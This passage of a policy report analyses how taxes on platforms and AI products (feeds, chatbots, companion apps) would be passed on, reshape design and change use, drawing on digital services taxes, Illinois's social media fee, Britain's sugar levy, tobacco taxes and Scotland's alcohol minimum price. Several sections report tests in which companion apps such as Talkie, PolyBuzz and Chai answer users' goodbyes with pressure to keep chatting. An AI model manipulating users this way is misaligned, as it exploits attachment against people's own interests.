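Several European countries tax large technology companies on revenue from local users, at rates of 2 to 5 percent. These digital services taxes cover things like online advertising and marketplace seller fees. Governments introduced them to raise money from companies that pay little profit tax locally, not to correct harm, but they are the best evidence of how platforms react to a tax on revenue.

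Google adds a surcharge to advertisers' bills. Meta absorbed the taxes for years, then told advertisers it would charge "location fees" from 1 July 2026, as Bloomberg's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe's Digital Taxes* (2026) reported. The fee depends on where people see the advertisement, not where the advertiser is based. The table compares the surcharges with the tax rates. The Google surcharges come from Hebous and colleagues, and the Meta surcharges from Social Media Today.

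| Country | Tax rate | Google's surcharge | Meta's surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| France | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Italy | 3% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Spain | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 2% | 2% |

An advertiser may not end up paying more when a platform adds a surcharge to its invoice. Google and Meta sell most advertisements by auction. An advertiser that values a click at $4 will bid up to $4 without a surcharge and up to about $3.81 with a 5 percent surcharge, which brings the total back to $4. If every bidder lowered its bids this way, the platform would collect the same total as before and still owe the tax.

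Real advertisers may not adjust so precisely, particularly when the fee is charged outside the campaign budget, as Meta's is. Langenmayr and Muddasani mention research by Lassmann and colleagues, who found in Facebook data that corporate taxes feed into advertising prices. So advertisers probably bear some of the digital services taxes, but we can't tell how much from the surcharges alone. The same uncertainty would apply to a tax on ChatGPT ads, which OpenAI also sells by auction.

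Apple has passed on digital services taxes through its app store. Michel, who opposes these taxes, writes in *The Washington Anti-DST Consensus* that Apple adjusted what developers receive in Britain, France and Italy, and raised app prices in countries such as Turkey, where the combined taxes were larger. A tax aimed at Apple may therefore already slightly reduce what a companion app receives from subscriptions sold through Apple.

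The Tax Foundation's *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax* describes how Amazon raised its fees for outside sellers in France and, a year later, by 2 percent in Britain. In Canada, Amazon added a 3 percent charge. A supplements seller interviewed by The Logic, a Canadian news site, estimated that the charge cost his company as much as another employee would.

Langenmayr and Muddasani followed the fees Amazon charged for storing and delivering other companies' goods in four countries that introduced the tax, using Germany, which didn't, as the comparison. To measure the effect on consumer prices, they compared goods that outside sellers offered through Amazon with identical goods Amazon sold itself, because the tax applies to seller fees and not to Amazon's own sales. The outside sellers' prices rose by 0.8 to 2.6 percent after the tax, depending on the country.

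In France, Spain and Britain, consumers paid between 1.1 and 2.7 times the amount Amazon owed in tax. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that rounding, increases in other Amazon fees and sellers' pricing strategies explain why the ratio exceeds one. In Italy the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.1, perhaps because Amazon absorbed part of the tax to stay competitive.

Books are a good check on the method because France and Spain restrict price changes on newly published books. The tax had no effect on book prices there, but in Britain, which has no such rule, book prices rose about as much as those of other goods.

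The estimate for Amazon's fees is less settled than the one for prices. *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2026) reports that fees rose by roughly the whole tax in most countries, while the paper's 2025 version put the average increase at about half the tax. *Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai, 2021) finds a smaller effect on consumers, estimating from two Amazon fee increases that about 45 percent of seller fees reached them. Those increases applied to only some products, so sellers who faced the higher fee had to compete with others who didn't, which may explain part of the difference.

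Before France introduced its tax, the consultancy Deloitte estimated, in a study for a technology industry association, that consumers would bear about 55 percent of it, businesses that use the platforms about 40 percent, and the large internet companies only about 5 percent. The Amazon results are broadly consistent with this estimate, although they concern goods that people buy with money. A feed or free chatbot has no purchase price that the company could raise to pass on the tax, so the company would probably absorb more of it or make the free service worse.

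### Illinois's ban on recovering its fee

Illinois has tried to settle the matter by law. Its social media fee starts in January 2027, and platforms can't recover the money by charging users differently "based on the geographic origin of the user's login, activity, or account registration" (quoted in Walczak). Users can sue a platform that breaks the rule, and according to EisnerAmper's *Illinois Enacts Statewide Social Media Platform Fee* (2026), platforms can't force them into private arbitration.

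Read literally, the ban allows a platform to raise its price by the same amount everywhere. Illinois has a little under 4 percent of the American population, so a fee of $6 a year per Illinois user comes to about 22 cents a year when spread across all American users. Nobody's price would depend on where they live, and people in Ohio would help pay a tax that their legislature never passed. Staats reads the law more broadly, as a ban on passing the cost to users at all. Enforcing that reading would mean deciding how much of a national price rise came from Illinois's fee and how much from other causes, such as higher running costs.

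The ban is also easier to apply to a subscription than to the ways a free product can pass on a fee. It covers the cost of access, features and services, but a platform could give Illinois users a shorter daily allowance or more advertisements without charging them anything. The ban may not protect advertisers either. Walczak thinks it might reach advertising prices, but the law refers to the location of the user who pays, and a charge modeled on Meta's location fees would depend on where the viewer is. A platform breaks the rule only if it sets different prices in order to recover the fee, which an ordinary user would struggle to prove in court.

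The ban may be struck down before anyone can test these gaps. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, a court has already held a similar ban in Maryland unconstitutional. The industry group NetChoice sued in September over the fee and Illinois's advertising tax, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Sues To Strike Down Illinois Taxes On Targeted Ads, Social Platforms* (2026). Even if the ban survives, it will probably do more to keep the fee off Illinois subscribers' bills than to keep the burden on the platforms.

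Such a ban may not be desirable for a corrective tax. If the tax is meant to make users weigh the cost of another hour, they have to notice a cost. A ban makes more sense when the government wants to change the company's conduct and regards users as the company's victims.

### Poorer and younger users

Taxes on tobacco and soda are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from poorer people. In rich countries, poorer people smoke more and drink more soda, but the taxes would be regressive even if everyone consumed the same amount. With a tax of $3 a pack, someone who smokes a pack a day pays about $1,100 a year, which is 5.5 percent of a $20,000 income and about half a percent of a $200,000 income.

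Defenders of these taxes reply that poorer people respond more to price, so they avoid more of the tax and gain more in health. Suppose poorer smokers buy 100 packs a week and richer smokers 50, and the tax rises from $2 to $3 a pack. If the poorer group cuts back to 60 packs and the richer group to 45, the poorer group's payments fall from $200 to $180 while the richer group's rise from $100 to $135. The richer group pays all of the extra revenue. But a poor smoker who can't cut down pays 50% more tax and gets no health benefit. The group averages don't show this burden, which for a chatbot would fall on dependent users.

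There is little direct evidence that soda taxes improve poorer people's health more than other people's. According to a review of recent studies by the Global Food Research Program (2025), Philadelphia's tax had not changed children's weight for their age or their obesity rate after two years. Differences by race and by enrollment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, were small and inconsistent. In Mexico, the price increases were associated with less obesity among adolescent girls but not boys. Two years is a short time for weight to change, so these results don't rule out a later benefit. But the claim that poorer people gain more rests largely on estimates of what they would drink if they had more self-control and better information. Even with those estimates, poorer households' tax payments lowered the best soda tax rate by more than their extra gains raised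 it.

How regressive an AI tax would be depends heavily on its size. Governor Pritzker's office expected the Illinois fee to bring in $200 million a year, according to The Independent's *This state might start charging a social media fee*. If platforms passed all of it on to Illinois residents in equal amounts, each would pay about $16 a year. That is 0.08 percent of a $20,000 income and 0.008 percent of a $200,000 income, so the fee would be regressive but hardly noticeable. A tax of $2.10 an hour, the rate that would correct the self-control problems measured in an experiment on social media, would cost the average participant about $1,400 a year, or 7 percent of the lower income and 0.7 percent of the higher one.

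Whether poorer people would pay more in total also depends on who uses these products and for how long. More than nine in ten ChatGPT users are on the free version, and poorer people are likely to be overrepresented among them, though a count of free users doesn't measure their incomes. Walczak argues that fees on accounts push platforms to put more behind a subscription, which hurts lower-income people who rely on free services. This argument is strong for a general assistant that helps someone write a job application, but people might benefit from losing some free access to a feed that keeps them up later than they intended.

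For companion apps, age is a clearer guide than income to who would bear a tax, because so many users are teenagers or young adults. Few teenagers have much income of their own, so their parents would pay part of any increase in subscription prices, while the teenagers would bear any cut in the free allowance. A government might want that effect, but a tax is a roundabout way to achieve it, because whether a teenager keeps the companion would depend on whether their parents can afford it.

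### Spending the money on the people who pay

The usual answer to regressivity is to spend the revenue on the groups that bear the tax. Sharing it equally among everybody would give each person back about what they had paid under a flat fee per user. It would not compensate heavy users. In the worked example of an app with 950 ordinary users and 50 heavy ones, an equal refund left each heavy user about $2 a month worse off, even after counting the harm they avoided.

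Closing that gap would take an extra $111 a month for the 50 heavy users, about 2.5 percent of the $4,375 that the tax in the example raises. Ordinary users would still come out about 44 cents a month ahead. Finding the heavy users is harder. A cash payment to anyone above a certain number of hours would reward the hours that the tax is meant to discourage. Free counselling or sleep clinics would avoid that problem, because people who don't need them have little reason to turn up, but they would help heavy users only as much as the services are effective.

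Actual earmarks are looser. Illinois presented its fee as a source of money for education, and the federal IRL Act would fund parks, libraries and clubs. Schools serve many of the young people who use these products. Clubs and parks might help people who spend their evenings on a feed, though those who have withdrawn from company may be the least likely to join. An earmark helps the people who pay only if it adds to what they already receive, and a state with a budget shortfall can put $200 million of new money into schools while holding back $200 million it would otherwise have spent on them. Illinois faced a shortfall of about $2 billion when Pritzker proposed the fee, The Independent reported.

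### Exempting smaller companies

Most digital taxes apply only to companies above a certain size. Shanske, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, defended this design in testimony on a proposed social media tax. He would exempt very small companies because they have high fixed costs, and he thinks it reasonable for a larger network to pay more because it extracts more value from its users.

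A threshold could in theory also keep more of the tax with the large companies, because a taxed company that raised its price would lose customers to any untaxed rivals that offer something similar. Britain's tax applies only to groups with at least £500 million of worldwide revenue from the taxed services and more than £25 million from British users. Hebous and colleagues report that only 18 groups paid it in its first year, and that five of them paid about 90 percent of the total. Google and Amazon still added the charge to their customers' bills, presumably because those customers had no comparable smaller platform to go to.

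The threshold does little for poorer users either, since a low-income person on a large feed pays whatever tax the company passes on. Size is also a poor guide to harm among companion apps. MiniMax's Talkie was among the worst in the goodbye tests, but the company's whole consumer business is so small that a threshold like Britain's would exempt it.

Exempting companies below a low threshold, perhaps a few million dollars, would spare start-ups the cost of filing returns and still tax the better-known companion apps. To protect light users and people on low incomes, the exemption has to apply to users instead of companies, for example through a charge that starts only after a certain number of hours a month.

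## Whether a tax would change how the products are designed

A tax can reduce harm by changing the product as well as its price. Most soda taxes charge by volume, so a company that halves the sugar in a drink still owes the same amount. Britain's Soft Drinks Industry Levy charges a lower rate on drinks with less sugar, and most of its effect came from companies changing their recipes. AI companies could also redesign their products in response to a tax, because they decide how a feed ranks clips and how an AI companion answers someone who says goodnight.

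### Britain's sugar levy

The government announced the levy in March 2016 and started collecting it in April 2018. Makers and importers paid 24p a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18p on drinks with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing below 5 grams. Pure fruit juice and milk-based drinks were exempt.

Sugar might have fallen without the levy, so *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) compared sugar levels after the announcement with an extension of the earlier trend. It used about 210,000 observations of drinks on supermarket websites between September 2015 and February 2019. Among drinks that the levy could reach, the share with more than 5 grams of sugar fell from 52 percent before the announcement to 15 percent by February 2019, which was 34 percentage points below the extended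 trend.

The timing also suggests that the levy caused the change. Fifty days after the announcement, the actual figures matched the trend. Fifty days before the levy took effect, they differed from it by 19.5 points, so more than half of the change came before any company owed the tax.

Scarborough and colleagues also looked at the exempt drinks. The share with more than 5 grams fell 8 points below its own trend, which they regard as little evidence of an effect. If whatever caused that fall also affected the taxed drinks, the levy's effect would be closer to 26 points, which is still large. The bigger weakness is that the trend before the announcement covers only about six months. The study also counted products on sale, not bottles sold.

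Sugar in supermarkets' own-brand drinks was already falling before the levy was announced, and by 2019 these drinks were only 9 points below trend, compared with 43.5 points for branded drinks. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* reports that only Tesco and Asda had publicly announced plans to cut sugar before the levy. It also found that the share of carbonated drinks with 5 grams of sugar or less rose from 16 percent in 2014 to 63 percent in 2018, but that rise includes cuts the supermarkets had already planned, so the levy's effect is better measured against the earlier trend.

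Luick, Bandy and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, tracked individual drinks at Tesco until March 2020. Of 87 drinks that started in the top tax band, 39 dropped below 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml and another 13 moved to the lower band. Only three of 175 exempt drinks with similar amounts of sugar went below 8 grams. The Scottish soda Irn-Bru went from 10.3 grams to 4.7. Sweeteners helped companies cut sugar, and the share of taxable drinks containing them rose from 73 to 80 percent.

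Companies reformulated their drinks so much that the levy raised far less than planned. First-year receipts were £240 million, against a forecast of £520 million, according to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025). In *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, an Institute for Fiscal Studies report, Brogaard and Vyas (2026) estimate that the levy cut calories from soft drinks by about 18 per person per day, and attribute nearly 80 percent of the fall to reformulation. Voluntary efforts have usually achieved less. Scarborough and colleagues mention an Austrian campaign that increased the number of drinks under its sugar target by 13 percent in seven years.

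### Why the steps matter

The levy's bands encourage companies to stop cutting sugar just below a threshold. Drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams of sugar made up 2 percent of soft drink sales by volume before the levy and an average of 10 percent afterwards. At current rates, cutting a drink from 5.1 grams to 4.9 saves its maker 19.4p a litre, while cutting it from 7.9 grams to 5.1 saves nothing.

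The bands also tax sugar more lightly in sweeter drinks. A drink with 5 grams is taxed at about 0.39p per gram, and one with 10.6 grams, typical of the top band, at about 0.24p. Vyas said in an IFS press release that the levy "gets the targeting backwards".

The government now wants companies whose drinks are just below the tax threshold to cut sugar further. From January 2028 the threshold will fall to 4.5 grams and the exemption for milk-based drinks will end, with an allowance for the sugar that milk naturally contains. The tax authority, HMRC (2026), explains the changes in a note on the draft legislation. The government first proposed a threshold of 4 grams but raised it after companies said further cuts would be difficult and costly.

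Brogaard and Vyas expect the 2028 changes to cut only about 0.3 calories per person per day. In their model, sugar from soft drinks falls by 2.1 percent if no company changes its recipes, but by only 1.1 percent if 65 percent of the newly taxed products are reformulated. A drink that goes from 4.9 grams to just under 4.5 loses little sugar and escapes the tax, so its price no longer encourages buyers to switch to a diet version. Companies that already paid to get below 5 grams will have to pay again to get below 4.5, and they may hesitate if they expect the threshold to keep changing. The government has promised not to change the levy again during this Parliament.

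A tax on AI design could have the same problem. Suppose a companion app paid extra tax if it responded to more than 10 percent of goodbyes by pressuring the user to stay. Chai, at 13.5 percent in the tests described earlier, would have a strong reason to improve a little, but PolyBuzz, at 59 percent, would save nothing by cutting its rate to 20 percent. The IRL Act's exemption for unranked feeds also sets a single threshold. Popa-Wyatt, who cites the sugar levy as a precedent, avoids the problem in her proposed levy on harmful exposure because each reduction in exposure would lower the bill.

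The comparison with sugar has limits. A drink's sugar content is printed on the label, and dietitians know roughly what sugar does, but nobody knows how much harm each feature of a chatbot causes. People also kept buying the drinks after the recipes changed, partly because sweeteners preserved much of the taste. AI companions could perhaps be made less warm without losing their benefits, since the warmer models in the British trial did no more for emotional health than the colder ones. But people found the warmer models more engaging at first, so a company that made this change might lose users to one that didn't.

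### How many hours a company aims for

A simple model shows which taxes give a company a reason to make a product less absorbing. Suppose the company's monthly profit from each user is

profit = r·m − ½k·m²,

where m is the user's hours per month, r is advertising income per hour, and k reflects the cost of making the product more absorbing, through engineering, testing and so on. Because this cost rises with the square of the hours, each additional hour is harder to win than the one before. It costs about k·m, so the company stops adding hours when k·m equals r, at

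m = r / k.

If r is $0.60 and k is 0.02, the company aims for 30 hours a month and earns $9 per user. A 10 percent tax on advertising revenue leaves it with $0.54 an hour, so it aims for 27 hours. A levy of $0.10 per hour instead leaves it with $0.50, so it aims for 25.

| Tax | Hours the company aims for | Tax per user per month | Profit per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | $0 | $9.00 |
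| 10% of advertising revenue | 27 | $1.62 | $7.29 |
| 50% of advertising revenue | 15 | $4.50 | $2.25 |
| $0.10 per hour | 25 | $2.50 | $6.25 |
| $0.50 per user | 30 | $0.50 | $8.50 |
| 25% of profit | 30 | $2.25 | $6.75 |

The fee per user doesn't change the target, because an extra hour adds nothing to the bill. A profits tax doesn't either. It costs the company nearly as much as the hourly levy but gives it no reason to let users leave sooner. The Illinois and Chicago user fees work like the flat fee in the table, so they should have little effect on design.

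An income of $0.60 per hour of use is a high estimate, and Kuaishou earns about $0.08. A 10 percent revenue tax would still cut the target by a tenth, but a levy of $0.10 an hour would exceed Kuaishou's income from that hour. The company would then have reason to discourage use unless it could charge users.

### Where the model could be wrong

The model leaves out the cost of serving each hour, and that cost makes chatbots more sensitive than feeds to a revenue tax. Suppose an hour still earns $0.60 but costs $0.30 in computing, and k is 0.01, so that the company again aims for 30 hours. A 10 percent revenue tax then cuts the target to 24 hours, compared with 27 without the computing cost, and a 50 percent tax removes the advertising incentive.

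The result also depends on what stops the company from seeking more hours of use. The model assumes that the company must spend money to win extra hours. But a large feed may be able to adjust its ranking for hundreds of millions of people at almost no cost per person, and stop at 30 hours because advertisers pay less for each further hour of the same person's attention. A revenue tax then takes the same share of income at any number of hours and doesn't change the target, while an hourly levy still lowers it. If the company instead stops because a pushier app would make people quit, neither tax has much effect, because the company loses both the income and the tax bill when a user quits. Outsiders don't know which of these limits matters most, and it probably varies between companies. An hourly levy is the safer choice because it works in more of these cases.

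Local taxes would have even less effect. If a company runs one version of its app for the whole country, and Illinois, with about 4 percent of the users, takes 10 percent of the advertising revenue earned there, the average tax rate is only 0.4 percent. The target falls from 30 hours a month to 29.88, or by about seven minutes. Britain is a large enough market to justify its own soda recipes, but a company would build a separate Illinois version of its app only if that saved enough tax to pay for the work.

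A company can also respond by showing more advertisements. If this raised its advertising income from $0.60 to $0.65 an hour, it would aim for 27.5 hours under the $0.10 levy instead of 25. Users would get a slightly worse product with most of the same temptation to stay.

Fewer hours of use might not reduce harm proportionately. A company that wants to save money would first drop the features that cost the most per extra hour of use, which may not be the most harmful ones. It might keep autoplay, which costs almost nothing, and cancel an expensive new feature that people enjoy.

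There is little direct evidence on any of this. Research on Europe's digital services taxes measured fees and prices, so it can't show whether a 2 to 5 percent tax changed how any platform ranks its content.

### Pushing companies towards subscriptions

According to Popa-Wyatt, Paul Romer wants to tax digital advertising revenue, with higher rates for larger companies, to push platforms towards subscriptions and away from capturing attention. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a similar tax. The reasoning is that a company paid by advertisers gains from each additional minute people spend on its product, while a company paid a fixed fee by its users has to offer something they think is worth the money.

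In the engagement model, whether a tax changes the business model depends on the rate. Suppose the app that earns $9 a month per user from advertising could earn $6 by selling subscriptions instead. After a 10 percent advertising tax, it still makes $7.29, so it keeps the advertisements. It switches to subscriptions once the tax exceeds about 18 percent, and at 50 percent, advertising would bring in only $2.25. The 10 percent tax in Illinois could therefore leave most business models unchanged, while the 50 percent rates in the congressional bills might not.

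*Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) models a platform's choice between advertising and subscriptions. The platform chooses advertising only if each user is worth at least a certain amount to advertisers, and a tax lowers the amount the platform keeps. In the model, moderating content can also make a platform more likely to choose subscriptions if users get fairly little out of posting. A tax and stricter moderation rules could therefore both push a service where most people only watch toward subscriptions.

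An advertising tax could push an assistant towards subscriptions much more easily than a feed, although the evidence of harm is stronger for feeds. Kuaishou, a short-video app, earns a little under $30 a year in advertising per daily user. If one user in sixteen paid, as on MiniMax's consumer apps, each payer would have to contribute nearly $40 a month to replace that income. A 50 percent tax would halve the amount to be replaced, but nearly $20 a month is still a lot for short videos. ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in about $1 a year per weekly user in late August 2026 and about $3 at its early December pace, and it already has more than 100 million subscribers.

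### What a tax would do to free chatbots

Advertising also pays for free service, so a tax could make that service worse. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a chatbot company that chooses the quality, advertising and price of each plan. In the model, better service costs more to provide but makes the advertising more valuable. Advertising makes the service less useful, for example because people trust the answers less or hold back personal details.

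In one illustration of the model, a full load of advertising reduces the service's usefulness by 60 percent. The company offers nothing useful to the quarter of users who value quality least, shows advertisements to about 60 percent and sells an ad-free plan to the top 15 percent. A 50 percent tax on advertising revenue would halve both of the model's advertising returns. Putting the halved figures into the model's formulas raises the ad-free share to about 28 percent, the shift Romer wants, but it also raises the share with no useful service from 25 to about 38 percent. A 10 percent tax raises the ad-free share to only about 18 percent and the share with no useful service to 27.5 percent.

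Some people who keep a useful service would gain from less advertising. Ji and colleagues find that advertising hurts even subscribers who never see it. A company with advertisements offers worse middle plans than one that sells only subscriptions, which lets it charge more for the same premium plan.

They also study a cap on advertising. A tight cap has the same drawback as a high tax, since a company that earns less from advertisements has less reason to provide good free service. In a setting where heavy advertising destroys 90 percent of the service's usefulness, a cap at 78 percent of the maximum load leaves consumers 55 percent better off than no limit, while a complete ban leaves them only 32 percent better off. In the earlier example, where a quarter of users already get nothing useful, even a slightly tighter cap makes consumers worse off overall because the company stops serving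 some people.

These are invented settings for a monopoly, and they don't show what would happen to ChatGPT. The model also counts everything people would pay for as a benefit, so it leaves out self-control problems. If a free companion keeps its users up at night, they may not be worse off without it. The warning applies best to free assistants that people use for work or study.

In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) consider a company that decides, for each question, whether to attach an advertisement to its answer. The advertisement earns money now, but leaving it out makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The company shows the advertisement only when the immediate income is worth more than the lost future income. If an advertisement brings in 1 cent and an ad-free answer adds 0.8 cents to expected future income, the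 company would still show the advertisement under a 10 percent tax on advertising income, which leaves 0.9 cents, but not under a 25 percent tax, which leaves 0.75 cents.

Competition pushes the company the same way, because annoyed users can go elsewhere. In the simulations, companies that advertised heavily earned more at first but later lost users and sold fewer subscriptions, and removing the advertisements afterwards didn't fully reverse the losses. If that is right, an advertising tax would do more good early, before a company has built its business around advertisements.

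### Subscriptions also reward keeping people

The main objection to this plan is that many companion apps already rely on subscriptions. In the goodbye tests, Replika, which sells subscriptions and carried no advertisements, did worse than Chai, which carries advertisements. Six apps are too few to show that subscriptions make behavior worse, but the results cast doubt on the idea that subscriptions would fix it.

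A subscription company earns money when people renew. Suppose an extra hour of chat costs 5 cents to serve and makes a user one percentage point more likely to renew, and each renewal is worth $60 in future profit. The extra hour then brings in an average of 60 cents, as much as in the advertising example. The company in the model by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues has the same incentive. It gives up advertising income because ad-free use builds up until the person subscribes. Long free chats lead Character.AI users to subscribe in the same way.

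Advertising and subscriptions do create different incentives for people who already use an app heavily. An advertiser may pay to reach someone in their fourth hour of the evening, but for a subscription company that hour uses computing power and probably adds little to the chance of renewal. The company's ideal subscriber would miss the companion badly but not talk to it very much, so subscriptions reward attachment more than time. Moving feeds from advertising to subscriptions should help, because the best evidence of harm from feeds concerns unwanted hours. The same change would help less with companions, because users can grow more attached without spending more time.

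A general tax on subscription revenue wouldn't help much either. A 10 percent tax would reduce the value of a renewal by at least a tenth, but the company would still gain far more from the extra hour than it spends to provide it. The tax would also apply equally to gentle and clingy companions.

A government could tie the tax rate to a product's design, as the sugar levy does, but have the rate rise smoothly instead of in steps. It could tax a companion app's revenue at one-fifth of the share of goodbyes that the app answers with pressure to stay. Flourish, which never pressured anyone in the tests, would pay nothing, Chai would pay 2.7 percent and Talkie, at 57 percent of goodbyes, would pay 11.4 percent. MiniMax's consumer apps, which include Talkie, are bringing in about $85 million a year. If all of that came from Talkie, MiniMax would save about $170,000 a year for each percentage point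 it cut from Talkie's share, and about $7.4 million a year if Talkie matched Chai.

A low tax would probably be enough to get companies to drop manipulative replies to users' goodbyes. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, these replies kept people chatting for only about 40 seconds longer on average, so a company would lose little chat time by dropping them. Nobody has measured whether they also make people more likely to renew their subscriptions. If they do, the tax would have to be higher.

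## Whether people would use the products less

If a tax reaches users as a higher price or a smaller free allowance, they may use the product less. No government appears to have tried this with chatbots, so the evidence comes from taxes on cigarettes, sugary drinks, alcohol and, in Uganda, social media. The benefit of a corrective tax depends mainly on whether the heaviest users cut back, so a fall in sales alone is not enough.

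### Cigarettes

Smokers respond fairly weakly to price. *Smoking prevalence and attributable deaths in Thailand*, a simulation of tobacco policies, reports that in most studies of low- and middle-income countries, a 10 percent price increase reduces cigarette consumption by 4 to 6 percent, an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.6. About half of the reduction comes from people who quit and half from people who smoke less. Those who quit gain most of the health benefit, because even a few cigarettes a day do serious damage.

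Young people respond more to cigarette prices than adults do, perhaps one and a half times to twice as much. *Cigarette Prices and Smoking Among Youth in 16 African Countries* estimates a youth elasticity of about 1.1 using the prices of local brands and 1.5 using those of foreign brands. Its comparison with adult estimates, such as 0.2 in the Gambia and 0.3 in Uganda, exaggerates the gap. The youth figures count both the young people who don't smoke because of the price and those who smoke less, while the Gambian figure covers only whether adults smoke and the Ugandan one only how much smokers consume. South Africa is a better comparison because it has estimates of both effects, which together give an adult elasticity of roughly 0.6 to 1.0.

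Researchers disagree about whether higher prices stop young people from starting. The Thai simulation cites evidence that higher prices have little effect. *Projecting the impact of strengthened tobacco control policy on disparities*, which simulates a $1.50 tax in American states, instead assumes that they deter each new group of teenagers. It also assumes that poorer people respond about two and a half times as strongly as better-off people.

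The difference between young and adult smokers probably applies to companion subscriptions too, since teenagers have little money of their own. It is a weaker guide to teenagers who use a free version. A tax that mainly discouraged existing users and did little to stop new ones from starting would do less to prevent attachment.

### Sugary drinks

Soda buyers respond more strongly than smokers. Andreyeva and colleagues pooled 33 studies of 16 taxes and found that sales fell by 15 percent on average, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 20 percent. The average elasticity was 1.59. None of the studies was an experiment, and results varied so much between places that the expected effect of a new tax ranges from a 38 percent fall in sales to an 8 percent rise.

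The evidence on what people drink is weaker than the evidence on sales. Andreyeva and colleagues estimated that consumption fell by 18 percent, but their estimate was also consistent with no change, and they rated most of the consumption studies as low quality. A smaller meta-analysis, *Systematic review on fiscal policy interventions in nutrition*, found no clear effect even on purchases. It had only five estimates, and removing one of them produced a significant fall, so Andreyeva's larger review deserves more weight.

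Philadelphia has taxed sweetened drinks, including diet drinks, at 1.5 cents an ounce since January 2017. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found that sales fell by 38 percent at chain stores in the first year (*Philly's Sugary Beverage Sales Drop 38% After Tax*, Dentistry Today) and by 38.9 percent at small independent shops (*Philadelphia tax on sweetened drinks led to drop in sales*, Penn Medicine). *Effectiveness of implemented global dietary interventions*, a review, describes a separate study in which purchases fell by 42 percent compared with Baltimore, which had no such tax, and another in which high school students were drinking 0.8 fewer servings of soda a week two years later.

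But there is strong evidence that children's weight did not change in the first two years of Philadelphia's tax. Gregory, Roberto and colleagues, in *The Philadelphia Beverage Tax and Pediatric Weight Outcomes*, followed 136,078 young people in the city and the surrounding counties. Their uncertainty range excluded a relative fall in body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight for height) of more than 0.009 standard deviations.

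Adults in California show a similar pattern. *City-Level Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Taxes and Changes in Adult Body Mass Index* (Liu, Young and colleagues, 2025) compared more than a million adults in four taxed cities and 40 similar untaxed ones. Average BMI in the taxed cities fell by 0.13 relative to the untaxed ones, or about 0.8 pounds for a woman 5 feet 4 inches tall, but the change was not statistically significant. The share of adults who were overweight did not change. BMI did fall significantly among adults under 40, who drink more soda than older adults. This could mean that people who drank more soda responded more to the taxes, but the study tested many groups, so some differences could be due to chance.

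Studies elsewhere found slightly larger effects, mostly among girls. In Mexico, as mentioned earlier, a 10 percent price increase was associated with a 3 percent relative fall in excess weight among girls, according to the Global Food Research Program. In Mauritius, there was no effect on girls or boys. After Britain's levy, obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 8 percent lower in relative terms, according to *Potential effects of sugar-sweetened beverage taxation on oral and systemic health outcomes*, but companies had also taken sugar out of the drinks.

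The benefits for teeth are a little clearer, as one would expect, because sugar damages teeth directly. The CareQuest Institute (2024), a dental research organisation, cites a 12.1 percent fall in hospital admissions of British children for extractions due to decay. In Philadelphia, tooth decay didn't fall in the general population, but among older children and adults on Medicaid, the number of newly decayed, missing or filled teeth fell by 22 percent. In the institute's own comparison, *Minor Restorations Decreased after Implementation of Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Tax* (2024), minor dental repairs fell in Boulder, Colorado, after its tax but rose in Philadelphia.

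Soda is one of many sources of calories, so even a large fall in soda sales may barely change people's weight. Similarly, people could use AI companions much less without becoming much less lonely. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour less each evening might see a friend or watch television alone.

### Scotland's minimum price for alcohol

Since May 2018, Scotland has banned the sale of alcohol below a minimum price, initially 50p per unit (10 millilitres of pure alcohol). This is not a tax, because sellers keep the extra money. Its advantage is that it raises prices most for heavy drinkers, who tend to buy the cheapest alcohol. *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* (Holmes, Morris and colleagues, 2026) estimates that under the 50p minimum, people who drank at harmful levels (more than 35 units a week for women and 50 for men) bought 58 percent of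 their units for less than 60p each, compared with 28 percent for moderate drinkers.

Public Health Scotland's *Minimum unit pricing reduces alcohol-related harm to health* (2023) estimates that alcohol sales fell by 3 percent. Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, estimated that deaths wholly caused by alcohol were 13.4 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, or 156 fewer a year. Hospital admissions fell by about 4 percent, but this could have been due to chance.

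The researchers projected Scotland's monthly death rate from its trend since 2012 and used England, which had no minimum price, to account for other influences. Using other comparison groups and leaving out the pandemic changed the estimate only slightly, to between 11.6 and 13.8 percent. They also reran the analysis as if the policy had started six months earlier, and found no significant effect. This is strong evidence for a policy that no one could test by experiment, though it assumes that nothing else changed only in Scotland at the same time.

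A 3 percent fall in sales could reduce deaths by 13 percent because the households that bought the most alcohol cut back the most. Wyper and colleagues also point out that the risk of death rises steeply with heavy drinking, so the same reduction in drinking saves more lives among the heaviest drinkers than among moderate drinkers.

It is less clear whether people dependent on alcohol drank less. Public Health Scotland's *Evaluating the impact of minimum unit pricing in Scotland* (2022) summarises research that included 706 interviews with people entering treatment in Scotland and northern England, before and after minimum pricing began. The Scottish interviewees averaged 168 to 192 units a week at each stage, with no clear reduction relative to the English interviewees, and their average weekly spending on alcohol rose from £83 to £107. By the last round of interviews, 29 percent said they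 had cut other spending. Some described eating less, borrowing money or going to food banks.

The minimum price alone can't explain the fall in strong cider drinking among Scottish interviewees. The share who drank it fell from 25 percent to 6.7 percent in Scotland, but it also fell from 19.5 percent to 8 percent among interviewees in England, which had no minimum price.

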